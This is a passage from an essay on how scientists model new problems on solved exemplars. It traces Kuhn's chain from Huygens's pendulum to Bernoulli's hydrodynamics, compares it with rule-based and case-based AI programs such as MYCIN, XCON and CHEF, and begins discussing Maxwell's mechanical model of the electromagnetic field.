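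Suppose the rod is turning at a rate ω when the bonds break. A weight m at a distance r from the pivot has speed rω, so by Galileo's rule it rises r²ω²/2g. If M is the total mass, the centre of gravity rises Σmr²ω²/2gM. The centre of gravity, at a distance d from the pivot, had fallen dq, where q depends only on the swing's starting angle and the angle reached. Setting the rise equal to the fall gives ω² = 2gMdq/Σmr². A simple pendulum of length L passing through the same angles has ω² = 2gq/L. The two pendulums therefore swing together when L = Σmr²/Md.

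For a uniform rod of length ℓ hanging from one end, Σmr² is Mℓ²/3 and d is ℓ/2, so L is two thirds of ℓ. A one-metre rod therefore has the same period as a weight on a 67-centimetre thread. For small swings, that period is about 1.64 seconds, compared with 2.01 seconds for a weight on a one-metre thread.

If the metre rod starts out horizontal and the bonds between its weights break at the bottom of the swing, the weight at the tip has fallen one metre and would rise one and a half. The weight at the midpoint has fallen 50 centimetres and would rise only 37.5. Only the weight 67 centimetres from the pivot would rise exactly as far as it fell. Galileo's rule therefore fails for almost all the individual parts of the rod, and Huygens kept the rule by applying it to the centre of gravity. To do this he had to see a rigid bar as a set of independent pendulums, though it looks nothing like them.

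Kuhn's account leaves out another solved problem that Huygens used. In a manuscript printed in his collected works, *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XVI. Percussion*, Huygens treated the rod as a rigid line of tiny balls that strikes a row of loose balls at the bottom of its swing. Each ball in the rod passes all its motion to the loose ball it hits, so the rod stops and the loose balls rise. This method comes from the theory of collisions, which Huygens had worked out in the 1650s.

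Some of Huygens's contemporaries rejected the comparison. One critic, whose objection appears in *Oeuvres complètes. Tome VIII. Correspondance 1676-1684*, said the proposition about the broken bonds was false because gravity acts quite differently. Daniel Bernoulli's uncle Jakob found the principle obscure and reached the same result by treating the pendulum as a lever.

### The tank

Daniel Bernoulli himself drew the link to Huygens that Kuhn describes. In the introduction to his treatise, he traced his main principle from Galileo through Huygens. Bernoulli and Bernoulli's *Hydrodynamics & Hydraulics* (1968) contains English translations of the treatise and of a rival one by his father, Johann. Johann called the principle the conservation of *vis viva*, or "living force", meaning mass times the square of speed. Daniel followed Huygens's wording and called it the equality of "actual descent"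 and "potential ascent", partly because some people, chiefly in England, disliked the other phrase. He had already built a theory of flowing water on the principle in 1727, when it was still under active debate, as Bistafa (2025) notes in *A New Theory on the Motion of Waters through Channels of Any Kind*.

The derivation is in the third chapter, which Ian Bruce has translated as Bernoulli's *Hydrodynamics Section Three* (2014). When a drop of mass m leaves a wide tank through a small hole at a depth h below the surface, the surface sinks very slightly. The effect on the centre of gravity is the same as if a mass m had moved from the surface to the hole. If M is the mass of all the water, including the drop, the centre of gravity has fallen by mh/M, which is the actual descent.

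If every particle then turned its speed upwards, like Huygens's freed weights, only the drop would rise appreciably, because the water inside the tank is hardly moving. The drop would rise v²/2g, lifting the common centre of gravity by mv²/2gM, which is the potential ascent. Setting this equal to the actual descent gives v = √(2gh). At a depth of one metre, the water leaves at √(2 × 9.81 × 1), or about 4.43 metres per second. If the jet pointed straight up and lost nothing to friction, it would reach the level of the water's surface in the tank.

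Bernoulli kept the imaginary release and the rule about the centre of gravity. Nearly everything else is different, since nothing swings, no rigid bonds hold the parts together, and water keeps leaving the tank. Unlike the pendulum problem, his also required assuming that water moves in layers, with all the particles in a layer moving at the same speed. The hardest step was probably to imagine the drop climbing, because water leaving a tank usually goes sideways or down.

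### How much of this was new

Kuhn wrote that once Bernoulli saw the problem this way, the long-sought speed of the jet followed at once. But Evangelista Torricelli, a follower of Galileo, had already published the square-root law in 1644. He compared the water leaving the hole with a body that had fallen freely from the surface, so he could get from Galileo's work on falling bodies to the jet without the solid pendulum. Bernoulli knew this, and remarked that the small hole was the only case mathematicians had understood correctly before him.

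In 1738, people who accepted the square-root rule still disagreed about the water's actual speed. Bernoulli reviewed the experiments in his introduction. One by the Italian Guglielmini implied the speed of a body that had fallen only a quarter of the depth, and others of his implied two thirds. Several by the French physicist Mariotte and others implied half. For a depth of one metre, a quarter gives 2.2 metres per second and a half gives 3.1. Bernoulli thought the true speeds had hardly differed. The experimenters had calculated them from the volume of water and the size of the hole, but a jet narrows after it leaves the hole. If a jet with the full-depth speed narrows to 71 per cent of the hole's area, this calculation gives the half-depth speed.

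Bernoulli's real advance was to treat holes of any size in vessels of any shape. For a straight-sided tank whose cross-section is n times that of the hole, his equation is x dz = (n² − 1)z dx − n²x dx, where x is the depth of the water and z is the height the jet could reach. If n is very large, the terms in n² dominate and z = x, which is Torricelli's law. If the hole has half the area of the tank's cross-section, the jet could rise to one and a half times the remaining depth when the tank is half empty, because the water in the tank has picked up speed.

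Torricelli's falling body is no help here, since the different parts of the water now affect each other's motion as the parts of a rod do. This is where Bernoulli needed Huygens's pendulum. Kuhn's chain is therefore better history of Bernoulli's general theory than of the formula for the jet. (Neither is the "Bernoulli equation" of modern textbooks, which relates pressure to speed. In his preface to the 1968 volume, Hunter Rouse says that it appears nowhere in *Hydrodynamica* and credits Leonhard Euler with the first rigorous derivation.)

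### Did the law do the work?

One could object that Bernoulli simply applied a general law. He wrote the law down, called it universal, calculated its two sides for a tank and set them equal. Today a student would call it the conservation of mechanical energy and use it to solve all three problems in a few lines. On this view, the problems resemble each other because they are instances of one law, and nobody has to notice the resemblance to solve them.

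Kuhn agreed that the three problems involve a single law, but he called its verbal statement, "actual descent equals potential ascent", "virtually impotent" by itself. A present-day physics student knows all the words and can solve the problems by other means. Kuhn asked readers to imagine what someone who didn't know even the problems could have understood from the words. Such a person could start to use the law only after learning, from examples, to recognize actual descents and potential ascents in nature.

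Bernoulli's text gives this reply some support. He warned that the principle, though universal, needs care because motion often passes into other matter. When soft bodies collide, or when water passes through several openings in a row, part of the potential ascent disappears, and sometimes nobody can predict how much. The statement of the law doesn't identify these cases.

Newton is perhaps better evidence. Nobody knew the laws of motion better, yet in the first edition of his *Principia* he wrote that the jet would rise to only half the depth of the water. One can get this figure by supposing that the weight of the column of water above the hole, ρgah, supplies the momentum that the jet carries off each second, ρav², where ρ is the density of water, a the area of the hole, h the depth of the water and v the speed of the jet. Then v² = gh, so the jet rises to h/2. This calculation applies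 the second law of motion with the wrong force, because it ignores the drop in pressure on the floor of the tank around the hole. Newton changed his mind in the second edition. Torricelli had found the right answer by analogy decades before the *Principia*. But this is only one comparison, and Benedetto Castelli, another follower of Galileo, had wrongly thought that the speed was proportional to the depth.

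Still, the general statement mattered more than Kuhn's account suggests. Huygens had worded his axiom to cover any number of weights that start to move under gravity in any way, explicitly including weights that press on or strike each other. Nobody could learn from a swinging rod that pressing and striking make no difference, and Bernoulli needed to know this before he could treat water as a collection of weights. Kuhn introduced the chain to illustrate that scientists often model one solution on another with only minimal recourse to general laws. Bernoulli relied on the law a good deal here, though he couldn't have used it without the earlier problems.

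McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, finds the same view of meaning throughout Kuhn's work. As McDowell reads him, a scientific term gets its meaning from its use in solving problems, not from a definition alone or from the object someone first pointed at when introducing it. Scientists extend the meaning when they extend the solutions. One of Kuhn's examples is a person who sees the needle of a galvanometer move and hears that "electric charge" caused it. She needs several examples, not just a good memory, to apply the term correctly in a thunderstorm. Some of those examples must be contrasting ones, since a magnet can move the needle too.

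"Potential ascent" fits this description well. A ball on a second slope actually climbs, the parts of a rod would climb if their bonds broke, and the water in a jet has only a calculated height. Bernoulli defined the term as the height the centre of gravity would reach if every part turned its motion upwards. But the definition doesn't settle what counts as the system or over what interval to compare it, so a reader has to decide both. McDowell's paper is mainly evidence about what Kuhn believed, and it doesn't independently show that terms get their meaning this way. It also describes the extension of solutions as not governed by rules, which conflicts with Kindi's view.

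### Kindi's exemplars that set rules

Kindi's argument that exemplars set rules starts from a problem in Wittgenstein. A rule can't determine by itself how people should apply it. Someone who is unsure how to follow a rule could ask for a second rule explaining the first, but might be just as unsure about the second. The explanations have to stop somewhere, and Kindi thinks they stop in training with actual cases.

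So far this helps Kuhn, but an example can't determine its own application either. A child who sees a piece of blue cloth and hears the word "blue" could take the word to mean the colour, the texture or the shape. Training settles which feature matters. The cloth then becomes a standard for using the word correctly, and in this sense the example has set a rule. Kindi concludes that Kuhn should contrast working from examples only with following philosophers' abstract prescriptions, such as "confirm your hypotheses". Sankey treats her argument as a corrective to Kuhn in *Revisiting Structure*, a review of the 2012 volume that contains her chapter and Nickles's chapter on whether exemplars can change.

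The later chapters of *Hydrodynamica* are close to what Kindi describes. Once Bernoulli had solved the tank problem, he had a procedure for solving others, which was to equate the potential ascent with the actual descent. He used it for vessels kept full and, allowing for lost motion, for water passing through several openings. A reader could follow it correctly or make a mistake by forgetting those losses. It is reasonable to call this procedure a rule, and it came from an exemplar.

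Kindi's account fits the earlier step from the pendulum to the tank less well. She contrasts science with law and medicine. A judge has to find out whether a new case is like the precedent, but scientists, as Kuhn described them, have already learned to see the likeness in their training. That is true of a student whose textbook groups similar problems at the end of a chapter. But Bernoulli had to find the likeness himself, as a judge does. He had studied under a father who made much use of *vis viva*, but nobody had trained him to see a tank of water as a pendulum.

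Kuhn had his own reason for avoiding the word "rule". He thought that recognising a likeness may be involuntary, as when we recognise our mother, and that we can speak of someone following a rule only if they could have broken it. Involuntary recognition is plausible for faces, and perhaps for swans, but much less so for Bernoulli, who built his comparison deliberately and had alternatives. His father's treatise covers much of the same material using forces between slices of water. Kuhn's reason for rejecting rules is therefore weak in the example he chose to show how scientists extend a solution.

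Nickles could accept most of Kindi's positive account. The regress supports the priority he wants to give cases, because a rule that depends on a standard example is useless to someone who has never met the example. He already allows that the procedures a program uses to retrieve its cases may contain rules. Kindi also points out that students don't need to remember the particular numbers in a worked example, which fits Nickles's doubt that experts store their textbook cases as separate records.

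Nickles could not accept Kindi's objection to reading Kuhn as a theorist of case-based reasoning. She thinks this reading credits Kuhn with an interest in modelling human thought that he didn't really have. In her view, Kuhn was clarifying how rules relate to a practice, as Wittgenstein did, and his early experiments in psychology were a detour. She may be right about Kuhn's main interests, though he did start writing a program to model how a child learns to recognise swans. But Nickles also wants to know how people find the similarities they use. Training explains how Bernoulli's readers could repeat his method on another vessel, but not how Bernoulli came to think of a pendulum when he was studying a tank.

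## Computer programs that reason by rules and by cases

Someone writing a problem-solving program has to spell out every step, including the ones that Bernoulli never explained. Nickles treats AI as a test of Kuhn's ideas because no other field has tried so hard to turn ideas about method into automatic procedures. He thinks the results favour Kuhn. Programs that relied on general rules disappointed, programs that used experts' rules did only somewhat better, and in the 1980s and 1990s a method that reuses old cases emerged as a possible alternative.

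### The General Problem Solver

In 1957 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working with the programmer Cliff Shaw, began the General Problem Solver, a program that kept its method of solving problems separate from its information about any particular problem. The method, means-ends analysis, compares the present situation with the goal, picks the most important difference and looks for a move that would reduce it. If something blocks that move, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal.

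The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. Three discs sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to get them all onto the third peg. The player may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The most important difference between the start and the goal is that the largest disc isn't on the third peg. The two smaller discs are in its way, so the program sets the goal of moving them to the second peg. For that, the middle disc has to go to the second peg, and the smallest disc is in its way. So the program first moves the smallest disc to the third peg. It finds the other six moves in the same way.

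The program doesn't need examples of solved puzzles, but people have to give it a description of the pegs and discs, a list of moves, a ranking of the differences and a table showing which moves reduce which differences. George Ernst and Newell eventually got it to work on eleven kinds of task, including logical proofs and integrals.

Nickles considers the program a disappointment because its general rules had little power and worked only on well-defined, tightly constrained problems. It had much the same weakness as Kuhn's physics students, who could do the algebra but couldn't set up the equation. Someone had to turn a situation into symbols before the program could begin means-ends analysis.

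According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell concentrated more and more in his later career on overcoming the limitations that kept his early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind. Soar, the system he worked on in his last decade, still stores its knowledge as rules, but it also learns from solved problems. Leake (1996) explains in *CBR in Context*, a survey of case-based reasoning, that Soar collects the steps that solved a problem and packages them for reuse.

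### Getting experts to state their rules

From the late 1960s, AI researchers developed expert systems, programs that apply detailed knowledge of one field to problems that normally need a human expert. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended drugs for serious infections. One of its several hundred rules concerned round bacteria that grow in chains and test positive with Gram's stain, a dye that divides most bacteria into two large groups. If a culture contained such bacteria, the rule counted this as evidence of strength 0.7 that they were streptococci. If another rule supported the same conclusion with strength 0.4, MYCIN added 0.4 of the 0.3 remaining between 0.7 and 1, for a total of 0.82.

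The builders of expert systems had to interview experts and turn their answers into rules. Nickles reports that some experts had trouble supplying any rules, while others supplied rules that looked like rationalisations or contradicted what they had said about a different problem. AI researchers called this the knowledge elicitation bottleneck, or "Feigenbaum's problem", after Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the expert systems approach. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) had listed acquiring experts' knowledge among the important problems in designing such systems. He also pointed to several systems that had reached expert level in science and medicine.

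Experts found it much easier to supply examples than rules. Leake writes that experts who resist attempts to distil their knowledge into rules are often eager to tell "war stories" about cases they have handled. Nickles thinks Kuhn had in effect predicted this, since textbook writers had long been collecting exemplary problems without much trouble.

### Did the rule-based approach fail?

Evidence from actual systems is more favourable to rules than Nickles's account suggests. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, which a physician unfamiliar with its methods had chosen from hospital records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added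 the treatment each patient had actually received, shuffled the ten prescriptions for each case and sent them to eight specialists elsewhere, who didn't know that one prescriber was a computer program.

The evaluators accepted 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with an average of 55.5 per cent for the five faculty specialists and 30 per cent for the student. MYCIN also covered every treatable infection, while two of the faculty specialists missed one each. But it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of eighty, and ten cases aren't many. It also helped MYCIN that doctors had already examined the patients and written up what they found. MYCIN's failures, though, partly reflect disagreement among the evaluators. In one case four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

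MYCIN never went into routine medical use, but XCON was used commercially for many years. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it for the Digital Equipment Corporation, whose customers could order a computer with many different combinations of parts. Orders often left out something essential, such as a cable. XCON checked each order, added what was missing and worked out where everything should go. If a cabinet held a certain kind of module and had room for a power supply but didn't contain one, a rule made XCON add one. Digital started using the program in 1980 and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year.

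Whether such results are disappointing depends on what people expected. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, complained that the flamboyant names "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had encouraged unrealistic expectations. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, acknowledged that rule-based systems had worked in highly specialised fields, but said that attempts to extend them to everyday knowledge had failed. Everyday knowledge doesn't divide neatly into fields, its rules nearly always have exceptions, and applying them to a particular situation requires much more knowledge.

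This is awkward for Nickles, because Kuhn was writing about mature scientific specialties, which are narrow and have well-defined problems, and expert systems did best in roughly that kind of field. The systems' trouble with common sense therefore doesn't show that a community of physicists works without rules.

The successes of rule-based programs don't refute Kuhn. He granted that someone could write rules to fit what a community had done so far, but doubted that the rules would keep fitting. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and Digital's staff were changing roughly half of them every year. Much of this was due to new products, which would have required updates to a library of old orders too. MYCIN's rules also owed a good deal to cases. Its developers drew on published series of patients and hundreds of records from three hospitals, as well as on specialists' experience.

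The elicitation bottleneck is still the best evidence Nickles has from expert systems. It shows that experts can perform well without being able to state their rules, but they might still be following rules unconsciously.

### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

Case-based reasoning grew out of research by Roger Schank and his students at Yale on how one experience reminds people of another. Watson (1999), in *Case-based reasoning is a methodology not a technology*, describes it as a cycle of four steps. The program retrieves an old problem similar to the new one, reuses its solution, revises that solution if necessary, and retains it as a new case once it has worked.

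Watson's first example is Wayland, which helped foundry engineers set up machines that inject molten aluminium into a mould, or die. The settings affect one another, so the engineers couldn't choose them one at a time. They used to look up a similar die and adjust its settings. Wayland searched about 200 earlier designs for the best match, used rules to adapt that design's settings and checked that the results were within design limits. If the casting succeeded, an engineer added the new die to the library.

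According to Leake, the method relies on the assumptions that similar problems have similar solutions and that the same types of problem keep coming up. Kuhn made a related assumption when he said that normal science needs phenomena that fall into clusters.

Wayland and many similar programs retrieve cases with a simple formula:

Similarity(T, S) = Σ f(Tᵢ, Sᵢ) × wᵢ

Here T is the new problem and S is a stored one. For each feature i, the function f measures how closely the two problems match, usually from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. The weight wᵢ reflects the feature's importance, and the program adds up the weighted scores.

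Suppose a library holds two solved problems, the weight on a spring and the jet of water from a tank. The new problem is to find how fast a floating block of wood bobs. The numbers below are invented, and each set of weights adds up to 1.

| Feature of the new problem | Match with the spring | Match with the tank | Beginner's weight | Physicist's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It involves water | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
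| It asks for a time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The force grows in proportion to the displacement | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

With the beginner's weights, the spring scores (0 × 0.7) + (1 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.1) = 0.3. The tank scores (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.2) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.66, so the program retrieves the tank, which doesn't help with this problem. With the physicist's weights, the spring scores 0.9 and the tank 0.18, so the program retrieves the spring. The stored cases and the formula are the same both times, so only the weights determine whether the program finds the helpful case.

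### Similar in what respect?

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar is almost uninformative unless we specify in what respect. No grouping is right for all purposes. At an airport check-in, for example, a spectator may group the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination.

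Counting shared properties can't show which things are more alike unless some properties matter more than others. Suppose a world contains only three things, a, b and c, and every possible group of them counts as a property that its members share. Then a and b share exactly two properties, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, and every other pair also shares two. In a world of n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so every pair is equally similar. Satosi Watanabe proved a related result and named it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as another swan is.

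Kuhn denied that scientists need to agree on an answer to the question "Similar with respect to what?" Goodman's argument doesn't contradict this, because training could make some features matter more without anybody listing them. That is roughly what Kuhn imagined happening to Johnny at the zoo. But the argument shows that the word "similar" explains very little by itself. The explanation has to come from whatever determines how much weight each feature gets. Kuhn's account needs training to set the weights, which people chose in Wayland, and he described the results of that training much better than how it works.

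Hahn and Chater point out that, given an unlimited supply of stored examples and fairly mild assumptions, a program that copies the category of the nearest example makes less than twice as many errors as the best possible method. But the number of examples it needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant features. No automatic method of weighting features is best for every task. When there are few cases, a program needs background knowledge to determine which features matter, and the more sophisticated programs relied on a great deal of it.

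Leake adds that the most similar case may not be the most useful. Some programs therefore look for the case that would be easiest to adapt. This approach fits Kuhn's examples better than the formula does. Huygens, for instance, compared a rod to a row of separate pendulums because he could use the comparison.

### CHEF cooks beef with broccoli

Hammond (1986) presents CHEF, a program that goes through the whole cycle. It created Szechwan recipes, and one of its tasks was to produce a beef and broccoli stir-fry.

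CHEF had no such recipe, so it looked for one that met as many of the goals as possible. A recipe for broccoli with tofu and one for beef with green beans would each meet two of the three goals. According to CogSci Summaries, CHEF gave priority to the goal that would be hardest to work into an existing recipe. Here that was the meat, so it retrieved beef with green beans.

CHEF then replaced the green beans with broccoli. It also used its knowledge about particular ingredients to add a step for chopping the broccoli into pieces. The rest of the recipe stayed the same, with the meat and the vegetable fried together.

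CHEF tested the new recipe in a simulated kitchen, and the broccoli came out soggy. Using rules about causes and effects in cooking, it traced the problem to the beef, which had released liquid into the pan. One step had created conditions that spoiled another step going on at the same time. One of CHEF's general strategies for this type of fault was to separate the steps. The repaired recipe called for frying the beef and broccoli separately and combining them at the end.

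CHEF stored the repaired recipe under the goals it met and the problem it avoided. It also stored the failure under the features that would predict it. When someone later asked for a stir-fry with chicken and snow peas, the program predicted another soggy vegetable and started from the repaired beef and broccoli recipe.

CHEF's repaired recipe shows an exemplar at work better than any single lookup does, because the program learned something about cooking that it could use on a different dish. But to learn this, it needed more than cases. It also used general information that Hammond had supplied in the simulator, the knowledge about ingredients and the repair strategies.

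### Reusing the solution or the method

CHEF took an old recipe and changed parts of it. Other programs store the reasoning that led to an old solution, including the choices made, and repeat that reasoning on the new problem. This is called derivational analogy, and Leake says it makes old cases useful for a wider range of problems.

In Kuhn's own example, Bernoulli solved the tank problem by reusing Huygens's derivation, with its imaginary release and its rule about the centre of gravity. He did not need Huygens's figure of two thirds for a uniform rod. A program that adapts finished solutions, as CHEF does, is therefore a poor model of what Bernoulli did.

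Derivational analogy fits Kuhn better, but it brings back some of the dispute about rules. To repeat a derivation on a new problem, a program has to leave out details that belong only to the old one. If it leaves out enough, the result is a procedure that anyone could follow without knowing the original case. Bernoulli's instruction to set the potential ascent equal to the actual descent is close to such a procedure, although Kuhn would add that nobody could recognise an actual descent without examples.

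### Where the cycle departs from Kuhn

The four steps match Kuhn's account easily. Retrieving a case corresponds to seeing a new problem as like an old one. Reusing and revising its solution correspond to modelling the new solution on an exemplar, and retaining it corresponds to adding an accepted result to what the community knows. But programs had the most trouble with revision, the step Nickles most needs to explain.

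Adaptation usually relied on rules. Leake points out that this brings back the elicitation bottleneck, since developers often choose case-based reasoning because nobody can state a good set of rules for the field. Many developers left the step out, so their programs found a relevant case and a person adapted it. Lockheed's Clavier suggested ways to arrange parts in an autoclave, a kind of pressurised oven. Compaq took six months to build a system that found earlier questions and answers for its customer service staff, and it paid for itself within a year. These successes show that old cases help people who already know how to adapt them, but not how anyone adapts the case of a spring to a block of wood.

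The size of the case library turned out to be less of a problem. Nickles notes that human experts often speed up as they acquire more information, whereas case-based programs, like expert systems, tend to slow down. He calls this the swamping problem. Leake, however, lists working systems with very large libraries, including one that used 87,000 cases to forecast demand on power plants. According to Watson, the electronics company NEC had a software quality control system that held more than 25,000 cases and had to respond quickly to over 150,000 users.

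Selecting cases carefully also helps. The makers of Cassiopee, a system for diagnosing faults in Boeing 737 engines, started with 30,000 failure reports, from which a specialist chose 1,500 that represented the range of faults. Textbook writers similarly pick a few problems to represent a whole field. Storing every case in a program omits this judgement about which ones should serve as exemplars.

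Nickles concludes that cases can't stay in memory in full detail. A program has to sort them into types and discard some of the context. This keeps the library of cases manageable, but it strengthens the most serious objection to his argument.

### Are the rules only hidden?

A critic can accept all this and still say that case-based programs use rules. The similarity formula is an instruction that applies to every case in the library. CHEF had general instructions for preparing ingredients and repairing recipes. If the program sorts its cases into types, the stored items are general too. On this view, the cases are just data to which the program applies its rules. If scientists reason like these programs, they also follow rules but haven't noticed them.

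Nickles replies that advocates of case-based reasoning accept this to some degree, but insist that the cases remain primary and keep their advantages over rules. For human reasoning, he relies on Kuhn, who conceded that laws may govern what happens in the brain but claimed that scientists don't consciously apply them. Nickles adds that they probably couldn't. A detailed knowledge of mechanics would hardly have helped the baseball player Willie Mays hit a curve ball. More radically, a follower of Kuhn could say that even applying a rule of logic depends on first recognising a pattern that the rule fits.

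The baseball example supports Kuhn's claim about what scientists consult. It doesn't help much with the programs, because the critic is talking about what happens beneath conscious thought, and programs have no conscious level.

Researchers in case-based reasoning have a more practical answer. Leake explains that a developer can put much the same knowledge into the cases, the measure of similarity or the adaptation rules, and can choose whichever is easiest. Cases are often easier to collect. A program can start with a few and add more when it meets a problem it can't handle, while a rule-based program needs rules from the start for every problem that might arise. These advantages remain even if the formula counts as a rule.

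Watson goes further and treats case-based reasoning as a general way of approaching problems that has no technology of its own, so a program can use rules for adaptation and still be fully case-based. This makes the objection harmless for engineers but weakens Nickles's argument, because the success of a program that may contain any number of rules can't show that problem-solvers reason without rules.

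### A test for telling rules from similarity

Hahn and Chater address a stronger version of the objection, that the two kinds of reasoning are not distinct at all. Any measure of similarity could count as a rule for computing similarity. Conversely, for any rule R, one can define a measure of difference D(x, y) that is 0 if R gives the same output for x and y, and 1 otherwise. Following the rule then amounts to treating things as similar when D is 0.

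Their solution is to look at how a program or a person compares a new item with stored knowledge. Suppose the new item is large, brown and furry and barks. One rule might be that anything furry that barks is a dog. A rule applies only if the item meets all its conditions. It is also more abstract than the item, and this one leaves out size and colour. Reasoning by similarity compares the item with a remembered dog, which is about as specific as the item itself, and a partial match is enough.

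This deals with both halves of the stronger objection. D isn't really a measure of similarity, because it has no degrees and ignores every property except the rule's output. The formula for similarity, for its part, may simply be built into the way a program works, without being stored anywhere as a rule that the program consults. Hahn and Chater compare this with the planets, which move in accordance with Newton's laws but don't follow them as a driver follows traffic regulations. Even if a program did store the formula, they think, calling it rule-based for that reason would be true but uninteresting. (A standard neural network falls outside both categories, on their account, because it doesn't compare its input with any stored rule or example.)

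By this test CHEF used both methods. It retrieved recipes that matched its goals only in part, which is reasoning by similarity, although it compared them on only a few selected features. When it chopped the broccoli, it applied a general instruction that would have worked for any dish. The hidden-rules objection therefore succeeds against adaptation but largely fails against retrieval. Defining a rule as something a person can apply without referring to a particular example gives the same result, because the similarity formula needs a library of recipes to work and the instruction about broccoli doesn't.

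The test doesn't answer Goodman's criticism of similarity. Hahn and Chater set aside both this criticism and a parallel criticism of rules, because together they threaten the whole of cognitive science and give no reason to prefer rules to similarity or similarity to rules.

They also report evidence that people do more than compare new problems with old ones. In one type of experiment, people learn to press a button for longer when they see a larger shape. When they see a shape larger than any in the training, they press for longer than they did in training. Someone who copied the response to the nearest remembered shape would press only as long as in training. This result counts strongly against pure reasoning by similarity, though it doesn't prove that people use a rule, because a very simple neural network can learn to do the same. It counts less against a theory in which people adapt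 old responses, but such a theory must explain how they do so.

Hahn and Chater conclude from work in AI that neither rules nor similarity can handle real problems alone. A rule-based program can use a general fact as soon as someone states it, but it learns badly from experience because many changes to its rules would fit the same new observation. A case-based program learns from experience by storing another case, but it can't directly use a general statement. People can learn in both ways, and Western legal systems combine statutes with precedents. Hahn and Chater's conclusion gives Nickles less support than he wanted, but it fits Kuhn's account of physics students, who learn from both a stated law and solved problems.

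## Maxwell's mechanical model of the electromagnetic field: reasoning with models

A case-based program begins by retrieving an old problem, which doesn't help if nothing in its library is close enough. James Clerk Maxwell was in roughly that position in 1861, when he wanted to explain by ordinary mechanics how magnets and electric currents act on things some distance away. No solved problem matched this one. Physicists had solved many problems about gravity, but Newton's law gives the force between two bodies without describing the space between them. Michael Faraday thought that space mattered, and pictured it as full of lines of force, like the curves that iron filings form around a magnet.

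Maxwell published "On Physical Lines of Force" in four parts in 1861 and 1862. In it he imagined a machine that fills all of space, thought through how it would run, and added parts when it didn't work. Nancy Nersessian, who studies the history of physics together with cognitive science, treats the paper as a leading example of model-based reasoning. Her chapter in the Cambridge volume comes right after Nickles's, and he leaves most of the discussion of mental models to her.

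### Vortices and idle wheels

Magnets behave as if Faraday's lines tended to shorten and push their neighbours away sideways. Maxwell needed a substance that would do both, and a spinning fluid does, because centrifugal force makes a whirling column fatter and shorter. If the column has density ρ and turns like a solid cylinder whose rim moves at speed v, the pressure on its side exceeds the average pressure on its ends by ρv²/4.

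Maxwell therefore filled space with tiny vortices whose axes lie along the lines of force. The speed of a vortex at its rim represented the strength of the magnetic force, and its density represented the material's magnetic permeability, μ, which is large for iron and equals 1 for air in Maxwell's units. The model reproduced the known magnetic forces if the density, ρ, was equal to μ/π.

But the machine would jam, because neighbouring vortices turn the same way and their surfaces therefore move in opposite directions where they touch. In gear trains, engineers put an idle wheel between two wheels that have to turn the same way. Maxwell similarly put a layer of small round particles between the vortices. Howard (2012), in *Maxwell, Hertz, and Boltzmann on Models*, quotes the passage in which Maxwell required the particles to roll without sliding and never to touch one another.

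Most idle wheels have fixed axles, but Maxwell knew of machines in which the wheels can travel. If the rims on either side of a particle move at the same speed, it spins on the spot. If they move at speeds of 10 and 6, it also drifts at half the difference, 2. Maxwell took this drift to be an electric current. Currents then appear where the magnetic force changes across space in a particular way, as Ampère's law requires. The particles also meet resistance when they pass from one molecule of the medium to the next, and the lost energy becomes heat, as in a wire.

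The same machinery could reproduce induction, which Faraday had discovered. When a current starts in one wire, a brief current runs the opposite way in a wire beside it, and when the first current stops, a brief current runs in the same direction as the first. Maxwell printed a drawing of the vortices and particles, with instructions for setting it in motion. Particles start flowing to the right along the bottom row and turn the vortices above them. The tops of those vortices push the next layer of particles to the left. That leftward current lasts only until the vortices above it are turning as fast as those below. If the first current then stops, the upper vortices keep turning for a moment and drive the second layer of particles to the right.

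### Elasticity and the speed of light

So far the model did not account for static electricity, the charge that stays on a rubbed piece of amber. In the third part of the paper, Maxwell made the vortices elastic. Nappo (2021) notes in *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies* that his reasons were partly mechanical. In an insulator, particles can't leave their own molecule, so an electric force moves them only slightly and distorts the vortices, which push back. This movement amounts to a brief current, which physicists call the displacement current, and Maxwell added a term for it to Ampère's law.

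An elastic medium with some density can carry waves. Physicists already had a formula for the speed of waves that shake a solid from side to side, V = √(m/ρ), where m is the solid's stiffness against changes of shape and ρ is its density. In Maxwell's model, the density was μ/π. On his assumptions, the stiffness was related to an electrical quantity by E² = πm, where E is the number of electrostatic units of charge in one electromagnetic unit. The speed is then √(πm/μ), or E/√μ, which in air equals E.

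Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had measured E in 1856, using only electrical apparatus. Their figure, which Maxwell used again in the later paper excerpted at physics.info, was 310,740,000 metres per second. Hippolyte Fizeau had timed a beam of light with a spinning toothed wheel in 1849, and Maxwell gave his result as 314,858,000 metres per second. The two figures differ by 1.3 per cent. Maxwell concluded that light consists of waves in the medium that produces electricity and magnetism. (Both figures were too high. The modern value is 299,792,458.)

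The close agreement depended partly on what Maxwell assumed about the medium's elasticity. The relation E² = πm holds if the elasticity comes entirely from forces between pairs of particles. For something like jelly, which changes shape easily but hardly compresses, his equations give E² = 3πm, and the speed falls to about 179,000,000 metres per second. He stated both limits and thought the first more probable. The model therefore implied that waves exist and gave a range for their speed, and Maxwell's assumption gave the highest speed in that range.

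### What Maxwell could not retrieve

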